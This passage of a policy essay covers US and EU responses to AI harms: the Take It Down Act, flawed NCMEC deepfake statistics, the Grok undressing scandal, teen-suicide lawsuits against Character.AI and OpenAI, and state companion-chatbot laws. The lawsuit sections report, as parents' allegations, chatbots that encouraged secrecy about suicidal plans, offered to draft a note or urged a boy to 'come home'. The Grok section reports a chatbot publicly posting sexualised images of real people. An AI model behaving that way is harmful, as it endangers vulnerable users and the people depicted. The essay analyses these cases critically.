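While the bill was in the House, Melania Trump held a roundtable for it at the Capitol on 3 March with Berry, Mani and other victims, her first solo public appearance since she became First Lady again. Her husband promoted the bill in his address to Congress that month. A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the biggest challenge for bills of this kind is getting time for a vote, and that this one moved quickly "because of" the First Lady. The House passed it 409 to 2 on 28 April, and the president signed it on 19 May.

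In Kingdon's terms, the problem had been visible since October 2023 and the solution had existed since June 2024, but political conditions did not become favorable until the spring of 2025. If House floor time is as scarce as the spokesperson's remark suggests, passing one bill can keep another from getting a vote. But no bill on frontier models was close to a House vote that spring, so any bill the Take It Down Act displaced was probably on another subject.

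The bill's backers are some evidence of rechannelling. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another AI policy group, had lobbied for the deepfake bill as part of the 2024 spending deal, and MacKenzie's *Senators Reintroduce Bill to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* announced the group's support again in January 2025. The text of the law, however, takes nothing from frontier policy. It requires no safety tests, audits or incident reports, and it places no duty on anyone for training a model.

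The Take It Down Act appears to have developed separately from the debate over catastrophic AI risk, and to owe more to the campaign against "revenge porn" than to fights over social media. States had been passing laws against revenge porn for 12 years, and Congress gave victims a federal right to sue in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The act's criminal provisions draw heavily on the SHIELD Act, and its removal duty resembles the notice-and-takedown system that American copyright law has used since 1998.

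AI did change the politics of that older campaign. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) argues that people used to blame victims for having taken or shared a nude photo. Deepfakes weakened that excuse because they can target someone who has never taken such a photo. NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* says the harm has become "universally imaginable". This is a plausible reason a bill covering both real and fake images got further than earlier bills on real ones.

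On the day of the signing, the White House's *ICYMI* collected several dozen reactions from politicians, companies and campaigners. The reactions focus on children, women, predators and Big Tech, and none mentions catastrophic risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn said the next bill she wanted to reach the president was the Kids Online Safety Act, which concerns social media. Later, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations* presented the Act as proof that targeted AI rules can pass without derailing innovation, which is close to what Cruz had argued in July 2024.

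### How the Act works

The criminal part applies to anyone who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person, or who threatens to do so in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause distress. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images that someone has created or altered with AI or other technology. The Congressional Research Service counts seven separate offences, with these maximum prison terms:

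| | Real image, adult | Forgery, adult | Real image, minor | Forgery, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publishing** | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| **Threatening to publish** | 2 years | 18 months | 3 years | 30 months |

When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. They must also prove that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern and that the victim did not voluntarily expose it in a public or commercial setting. If the image is a forgery, they must prove that the victim did not consent to its publication. If it is real, they must prove that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the victim expected privacy when the image was made or obtained.

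For images of minors, the law does not consider consent or public concern. It requires only that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Images already covered by certain federal child exploitation laws remain under those laws.

The Act does not make it a crime to create a deepfake without publishing it or threatening to, though some press accounts said it did. The Act also doesn't define "publish", so a court might decide that sending a picture to one person in a private message doesn't count. That could matter a lot in schools, where students often send pictures from phone to phone.

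The second part of the Act covers platforms, mainly websites and apps that host their users' content, but exempts email and broadband providers. A victim, or someone acting for them, sends a signed notice that identifies the image, gives enough information to find it, and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the process. The FTC can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice, even by nonprofits, which it cannot usually regulate.

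The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions distinguish real images from digital forgeries, but its removal duty mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A platform could therefore argue that it has no duty to remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service describes this reading and a better one, in which the term covers both real images and forgeries because the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction.

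### The free-speech objections

Most critics accepted the law's aim but objected to its removal system. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image up, but is not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. Platforms have two days to decide, so the safest course is to remove whatever people complain about. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected platforms to rely on automated filters, which often flag legal material. *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act to fight 'revenge porn'* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of this kind of abuse, also had "serious reservations". The initiative gave the example of a journalist's photographs of a topless protest on a public street.

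Others worried about leaving enforcement to the FTC. Trump had recently fired two Democratic commissioners, and Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told K-12 Dive that combining a partisan commission with an ambiguous law would likely lead to "weaponized enforcement". House Democrats feared instead that a weakened FTC would be unable to enforce the takedown requirement at all.

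NNEDV supported the law's intent but listed several defects, two of which look overstated. It warned that the law would miss sites that select their own content, including many that specialise in revenge porn, but the Congressional Research Service reads the definition of a platform as covering any site that publishes such images as a regular part of its business. NNEDV also noted that victims need not give a web address, though they must give enough information for the platform to locate the image. Its complaint that the Act has no penalty for false reports is stronger.

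The sponsors mainly defended the criminal provisions. Cruz told the Senate that Booker could not have free-speech concerns, because he had already accepted the same intent requirements and exceptions in the SHIELD Act, and that realistic child pornography was not protected speech. The courts may well agree with him about these provisions, since the highest courts of six states have upheld similar criminal statutes. But those statutes did not require platforms to remove content within 48 hours, which is the part of the law that most critics attacked. The sponsors' best evidence for that requirement is the Aledo case, in which a platform with every opportunity to act voluntarily took eight and a half months. The delay strongly supports a deadline, but it does not justify leaving out a penalty for false reports or a way for users to appeal.

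### Enforcement so far

The criminal provisions took effect at once. In April 2026 James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, became the first person convicted under them when he pleaded guilty to harassing several victims. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 AI models on his phone. His devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and others made with AI, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years for all his crimes. The Act's own offences carry at most three years each, so the other charges probably account for most of the sentence, and the case is little guide to how courts will treat a teenager who shares a fake picture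 of a classmate.

The FTC began enforcing the platform duty on 19 May 2026 and opened a website for complaints. That month it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Act doesn't ban such tools; the FTC sent the letters because the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. In September the FTC was still encouraging victims to come forward in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No lawsuit against a platform seems to have followed by then, so fears that enforcement would be heavy-handed or feeble remain untested.

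### How large is the harm?

The most widely quoted figures come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that runs the CyberTipline, where American online companies must report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. NCMEC logged 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million for 2025, which would be a 22-fold rise in a year.

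Most of that rise was an error. More than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning images from the public web for matches with known abuse images before using them to train its AI models. Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. People at the company reviewed 1,098,047 of the reports and found that 99.6 percent were false positives. They confirmed 4,376, and Amazon retracted the rest.

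The confusion began with the reporting form, on which companies tick a single box marked "Generative AI" whether they have found an AI-made image, a user trying to make one, or an old photograph in training data. In the summer of 2025, the *New York Times* described the 485,000 AI-related reports from the first half of that year as a flood of AI-generated abuse images, but at least 78 percent of the reports involved no such image. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied the reporting system, wrote to NCMEC in January 2026, after Bloomberg revealed what Amazon's reports contained. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that a press release for a Senate bill had cited the *Times* article. NCMEC answered that it was modernising the form, but that companies decide how much detail to give and Amazon had given almost none. Amazon also helps to fund NCMEC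 and has a seat on its board, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

By August 2026 NCMEC had cut the 2025 figure to "more than 400,000". The revised version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides it as follows:

- over 145,000 reports of users who applied AI to an abuse file, or altered one, without a text prompt
- over 30,000 of users who uploaded a file and used text prompts to try to generate abuse material
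- over 12,000 of abuse material in training data
- over 7,000 of users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material
- over 3,000 of other uses, such as exploitation through chat
- over 200,000 with too little information to tell

That is still about six times the 2024 figure, but even this comparison is unreliable. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If those also came from scanning training data, almost half of the 2024 total may have been unrelated to AI-made images.

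Reports are also a poor guide to the number of victims. One child's picture can appear in many reports, and a report of an attempt may involve no new picture. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025. This is surely an undercount, since it includes only identified children. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while companies labelled only about 11,000. None of these figures include adults.

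The inflated numbers cannot have helped pass the Take It Down Act, because they came out after Trump had signed it. Its supporters relied on a few named victims, much as research on focusing events would predict. But journalists and at least one Senate office were badly wrong for half a year about the scale of a harm that was already happening, which weakens the contrast between harms that have happened and harms that are only forecast.

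### The Grok scandal and the DEFIANCE Act

In late December 2025, X users began using Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. Grok posted many of the results in public replies. X restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries objected. Eight months earlier, X's chief executive at the time had attended the signing of the Take It Down Act and promised to help make the internet safer, especially for children.

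The Act was poorly suited to this case. The removal duty would not begin until May. Prosecutors could charge a user who knowingly published a fake nude, but Congress had written the Act with a different situation in mind, in which someone makes an image with one company's app and posts it on another company's site. Here the same chatbot made the image and posted it. It would be hard to prove that xAI had "knowingly" published anything. The Act also gives victims no right to sue.

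The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of deepfakes a clear right to sue. The 2022 federal law on revenge porn already allows lawsuits, but it doesn't expressly mention digitally made images, so these victims can't be sure it covers them. The Senate passed an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, but the House let it expire. On 13 January 2026, with the Grok images in the news, the Senate passed the bill again by unanimous consent. It then returned to the House, where it had previously had support but no floor time. As with the Take It Down Act, a scandal could bring the Senate to agreement within days, but that was not enough to make the bill law.

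### The European ban and the postponed duties

The European Union went further and banned the tools. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance site, dates the political agreement to 7 May 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December and covers AI systems for making fake nudes of real people without their consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

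The law bans a scandalous product in one article and delays broader safety rules in another, but the order of events suggests that these were two separate bargains rather than a case of one concern displacing the other. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, weeks before the Grok scandal, on the grounds that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The ban was added to a package that was already under way.

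A weaker connection is still possible, since adding a popular ban may have made the package easier to support for members of the European Parliament who disliked the delay. Showing that would take evidence of a trade, such as a party group that dropped its opposition to the delay in return for the ban.

The package postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which are mostly those used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and medical devices. It did not postpone the rules on catastrophic dangers from the largest general-purpose models, which are in a different chapter and had applied since August 2025. Even if a trade were proven, then, it would not show that catastrophic risk had lost priority. The delay leaves people waiting longer for protection from faulty systems that might wrongly deny them a job or a loan, and some of them, like the victims of deepfakes, have already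 been harmed.

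## Teen suicides and companion chatbots: the cases and what they show

The Take It Down Act punishes people who use AI to hurt someone and requires websites to remove the resulting material. In the teen suicide cases, families blame the AI product and the company that built it, which brings these cases closer to the debate over frontier models. The deaths of Sewell Setzer III, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine have figured most in American politics. No jury has decided any of the three cases, and most of what the public knows about the teenagers' conversations with chatbots comes from complaints written by their parents' lawyers.

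### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

On the Character.AI app, users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or characters that users have made up. Setzer, who lived in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

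Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations in a May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Garcia alleges that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Some of the chats were romantic or sexual. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. His parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a last few messages with the chatbot, which asked him to come home to it. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

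The companies' main defence was that the First Amendment protects even speech "allegedly resulting in suicide", as Futurism quotes their motion. They also argued that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service, and that they had no legal duty to prevent Setzer's death. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

Conway let most of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's facts are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim, so her order contains no finding about why Setzer died. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the companies had relied on analogies with video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words express anything. She allowed the product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about the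 ideas in the chats. She also accepted that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. Brittain (2025) reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* that Google stayed in the case too.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory." Courts had rejected earlier suits that blamed video games for violence and Dungeons & Dragons for a suicide, and Conway did not settle how chatbots differ from those games. Her distinction between design and ideas is also hard to draw, because Garcia counts the characters' stuttering and other human mannerisms as design defects, but on a text app those mannerisms consist of words.

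Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case on confidential terms, so no appeal court will resolve these questions in it. By then Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats. In October 2026 the company declared bankruptcy. In *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so the litigation may not have caused the bankruptcy.

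### Juliana Peralta

Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023, more than three months before Setzer. Her parents sued Character.AI and Google in September 2025. They allege that she repeatedly told a Character.AI chatbot she was thinking of suicide, and that it responded supportively but never directed her to a crisis line, alerted an adult or ended the conversation. They also allege that chatbots drew her into sexual conversations. Character.AI declined to discuss the litigation but said it took users' safety seriously and had invested heavily in it. Google said it had no part in designing or running the app. The two companies agreed to settle this suit and others in January 2026.

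The 13-year-old girl's parents mainly allege that the product failed to act, while Garcia also alleges that it created the attachment that led to her son's death. A failure to act is easier to fix, since a company can add a message with a crisis hotline number without changing what makes the app appealing. It is also harder to link to a death, because nobody can know whether the girl would have called.

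Peralta may have been the first of the three to die, but her death became public last. Her parents sued 22 months after she died, and that gap supports the view that the lawsuit was the focusing event for policy.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), filed by Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, he first told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in late 2024. His parents allege that over the following months the chatbot gave him information about methods, urged him to keep his intentions from his family, and offered to help write a note.

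In their complaint, the parents' lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They say OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but the system never stopped a conversation. It gave the last photograph Raine uploaded a risk score of zero. The lawyers contrast this with ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted text.

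OpenAI first responded publicly in a blog post on the day of the suit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company promised to refine how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Its formal answer in court that November was much more combative. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death, said the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and argued that he had broken its terms of use and bypassed its protections. It also said his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used ChatGPT.

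The parents' complaint supports that last point by quoting Raine telling ChatGPT he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The parents also concede that the chatbot sometimes included crisis resources in its answers. The two sides therefore agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, but they disagree about whether months of conversation with the chatbot, with occasional referrals, made his death more likely, and whether OpenAI should have built it to do something else.

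Part of the parents' lawsuit draws on the debate about catastrophic risk. They allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to beat a Google event by a day, and that this cut months of safety testing to a week. As evidence they cite complaints from OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, and the resignation of Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future AI systems. In a small way, warnings from people worried about catastrophe were thus redirected to a wrongful-death suit. But the preparedness team tested for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and more time for those tests might have revealed nothing about how the model would behave over months with a distressed teenager.

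### The lawsuits multiply

In February 2026 a judge joined the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, the families are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

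Many of the people in these suits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the dead in five of the early cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A law that protected only minors would not have covered the three adults. Politicians have nevertheless mostly treated chatbot suicide as a child safety problem.

The Social Media Victims Law Center, founded in 2021 to sue social media companies over harm to young people, brought Garcia's case with the Tech Justice Law Project. In their petition to coordinate the ChatGPT cases, the two firms describe their approach as applying traditional product liability to technology companies. The lawyers, the legal theory and the focus on young users were all in place before anyone sued over a chatbot, which is good evidence that these lawsuits grew separately from concern about catastrophic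 risk.

The states followed a similar path, with Florida suing OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, and many of their arguments repeat those they had used against Meta, which settled in August. In their complaints, the states also accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and warn of "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. The states had already used consumer-protection law to protect children from social media. Here they used it to raise a frontier risk without waiting for a statute on frontier AI, though no court has yet decided whether this will work.

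### Five weeks in 2025

Garcia's suit received national coverage in October 2024, and two more families sued Character.AI in Texas that December. Congress did not hold a hearing on chatbots and children until the following September, after several things had happened in quick succession:

- **14 August 2025:** Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.
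- **25 August:** Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions wrote to leading AI companies, citing the Meta rules, and warned that companies which knowingly harmed children would answer for it.
- **26 August:** The Raines sued OpenAI.
- **11 September:** The FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored the effects of their chatbots on children. They were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.
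- **16 September:** A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots".

The first item on this list was a leaked Meta document, not a death. A company can call a suicide a tragic exception or a misuse of its product, but Meta could not say that about the rules in the document, because its own staff had approved them. The attorneys general wrote a day before the Raine suit was filed, so that case cannot have prompted them. Repeated events seem to have mattered more than any single one, as research on policy windows would predict.

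The FTC's orders also suggest that Washington had not simply lost interest in AI safety. Eight months after Trump revoked Biden's rule on reporting safety tests, an agency led by his appointees ordered some of the companies covered by that rule to explain how they tested whether their products were safe for children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to collect information for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

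At the hearing, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who withheld her name told senators about their children. In written testimony, Garcia (2025) warned that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the senators, "This is not a theoretical problem" (Torney, 2025). Cruz had drawn nearly the same contrast between real and theoretical problems in 2024 to dismiss existential risk, but Torney was arguing for stronger regulation and did not present child safety and catastrophic risk as competing concerns.

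People in the political debate also tended to present allegations as facts. In a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2026), the campaigner Dawn Hawkins asserts that the chatbot "fueled" Setzer's suicidal thoughts and that he died hours after it urged him to come home. Conway's order reports the first claim only as his mother's belief, and by her account he shot himself moments after the last message. A senator who read only the statement would not have known that no court had yet tested its claims.

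Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, later sponsored the GUARD Act, a bill on companion chatbots. California legislators were already working on two bills, SB 243 and AB 1064. But less than two weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to federal testing for risks such as loss of control. This suggests that concern for children had not displaced concern about catastrophic risk, since Hawley was one of the people most likely to show such a shift early.

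### How common is companion use?

Common Sense Media's survey, which Torney presented to the Senate, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion and that more than half used one regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. The 72 percent includes teenagers who tried one out of curiosity, so the survey shows that exposure is very common, but not that most teenagers have a close relationship with a chatbot. In an earlier survey by the group, seven in ten teenagers said they used AI chatbots, while only 37 percent of their parents knew.

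Common Sense Media also tested Meta's chatbot with accounts made to look like teenagers'. The chatbot responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations that clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. The group was campaigning at the time to keep under-18s off Meta's companions, but *The Washington Post* reviewed the tests, and Torney told the Senate that others had reproduced many of the results. Such tests are good evidence that a safeguard fails, but they can't show how often it fails for real teenagers, because the testers were looking for failures.

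Research on wellbeing points in both directions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The longest experiment lasted only a week. McBain and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025) estimated that about 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from generative AI. Most of them found it helpful, but that doesn't show it made them safer.

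Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to different types of chat with ChatGPT for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more and to socialise less. But participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The lawsuits involve suicidal teenagers who used chatbots over many months. None of these studies followed such teenagers for that long, and it would be hard to do so ethically.

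### From a percentage to a number of deaths

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many news reports used a number like this. It estimates how many users show these signs, though readers can easily mistake it for a measure of harm done by ChatGPT.

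OpenAI's estimate can be compared with how common suicidal thoughts are in the general population. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 5 percent of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and about 1.4 percent had made a plan. OpenAI's 0.15 percent is much lower, but it covers a week rather than a year.

If each adult who made a plan was in that state for just one week, about 0.027 percent (1.4 ÷ 52) would be planning suicide in any given week, and OpenAI's figure would be more than five times the ordinary rate. If the state lasted six weeks on average, the weekly rate would be 0.16 percent, almost exactly what OpenAI found. The survey does not record how long a plan lasts, so the comparison cannot show whether ChatGPT's users are unusually suicidal. It is also inexact because OpenAI's users live all over the world and include teenagers,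 many people who are planning suicide never tell a chatbot, and software that looks for rare signs in hundreds of millions of accounts will make mistakes.

Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, according to World Health Organization estimates. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it shortly before they died, as they would have used a search engine.

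If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1 percent, it would cause about 720 more deaths a year, and it would prevent about as many if it lowered the risk by 1 percent because some people found comfort or a helpline number there. Either number would be far larger than the number of families who have sued. OpenAI's 0.15 percent figure can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk, because it measures only the share of users who bring suicidal plans to ChatGPT, not what happens to them afterward.

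OpenAI also tested how well its models handled such conversations. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult ones, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Applying the remaining 9 percent to the 1.2 million people would not give a reliable count of weekly failures. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often, but a single person may have many conversations in a week.

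### What the cases can establish

Chat logs are very good evidence of how a product behaved. If the counts in the Raine complaint are accurate, OpenAI's software detected a boy in danger hundreds of times over several months, and the company had not connected that detection to anything that would interrupt the conversation. One case is enough to prove that this gap existed. The logs may be incomplete or selectively quoted, but OpenAI holds the full record and can correct the complaint's account, as it tried to do with its own count of referrals to help.

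The log is much weaker evidence about why someone died, because no one can tell from it what Raine would have done without ChatGPT, or with a version that refused to discuss suicide. Courts have to answer that question for one person at a time, and can do so on the balance of probabilities, with testimony from relatives and experts. A verdict for the Raines would therefore be a finding about their son and would not measure the risk to other users.

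The number of lawsuits can't be used to calculate how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Lawyers choose cases with damaging chat logs, parents have to find those logs first, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue. The rise from 12 coordinated cases to 33 in ten months partly reflects publicity and the work of law firms. A reliable estimate would need data that only the companies and public health authorities hold, such as chat records linked to death records, with a comparison group of similar people who did not use chatbots.

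How much this matters depends on the proposed law. To justify requiring chatbots to interrupt conversations about suicide and offer real help, legislators need to show little more than that products have failed to do so, and the cases show that. Barring minors from companion chatbots is harder to justify from the same evidence, because it would also take the product away from teenagers who come to no harm and from some who may benefit. Legislators who favour a ban are relying on a forecast of how many children it would save. They can point to real victims, which advocates of frontier rules cannot, but both groups have to guess at the size of the risk.

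## Chatbot laws and who shaped them

The first laws on companion chatbots required companies to do little more than tell users that a chatbot was not human and have a plan for users who talked about suicide. Within a year California had moved on to risk assessments and outside audits, which its legislature had earlier tried to apply to frontier models. Companies opposed some of the chatbot bills and helped write others, so these laws are a good test of the substitution hypothesis.

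### The first laws: New York and SB 243

New York acted first. Legislators passed its companion law in the 2025 state budget, and it took effect in November. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that the companion is not human. These duties cover users of every age, but only the attorney general can enforce them.

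In California, Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and almost seven months before the Raines sued OpenAI. Newsom signed it on 13 October. The text, which appears in a database of AI laws as AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), has these main parts:

- **Disclosure:** The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human.
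- **Suicide protocol:** The chatbot may not talk to anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis line. The operator must publish the details.
- **Minors:** If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
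- **Annual reports:** From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use.
- **Right to sue:** Anyone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

The suicide protocol is the law's strongest part. It protects adults as well as children, and it addresses the failure to act on detected danger that the Raine complaint describes. But a referral satisfies the law even if the conversation continues as before.

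The rules for minors are weaker because they apply only when the operator "knows" a user's age, and a company that never asks will know of few minors. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every night will never see a break reminder, because the sessions are too short to trigger one. The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret, since a high number could mean a company has many suicidal users or is good at noticing them.

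The version of SB 243 that passed the state Senate would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating users' engagement, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, but the final text has no such ban. CalMatters (2025) reported that Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media had both supported the bill, but decided that its authors had conceded too much to the industry and backed a rival bill instead. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the finished law "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Steyer had an interest in promoting the rival bill, and his verdict is unfair to the law's suicide protocol, but it's close to right about the rules for minors.

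### AB 1064: from an audit to a near-ban

The rival bill, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, began as a requirement for safety audits. In an audit, someone outside the company checks how it tested a product, what it found and what it changed. A product with known flaws can still pass if the company has dealt with them sensibly.

The version that reached Newsom would instead have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts or violence, or engaging in sexual conversation. This standard depended on what the chatbot might do, however carefully the company had tested it. A language model's output varies from one conversation to the next, so nobody can show that a harmful reply will never occur. Even the updated GPT-5 failed some of the hard conversations in OpenAI's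 own test, and those failures would probably have been enough to make harm foreseeable.

Newsom gave much the same reason for his veto. He called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but thought it could unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all. He promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the resulting bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

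The day after the veto, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. In *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan blamed industry lobbying for the defeat of a bill that it said would have kept such features away from children. OpenAI's lobbyists and other industry groups had opposed the bill, AB 1064. But Newsom's objection was a reasonable reading of the text, and he would have had grounds for it without any lobbying. The audit version would have avoided the problem, because a company can pass an audit without proving that its product is harmless.

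### What the state laws of 2026 share

Most of the chatbot laws that followed in 2026 resemble SB 243 more than AB 1064. They combine disclosure, a crisis protocol and some extra rules for minors. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report by a Washington technology policy think tank, finds that Oregon, Washington, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, Iowa, New Hampshire and New York take approaches to suicide like California's. Some of these states are run by Republicans and others by Democrats. Referring a suicidal teenager to a crisis line costs companies little and offends almost nobody, which helps explain why the idea spread so fast.

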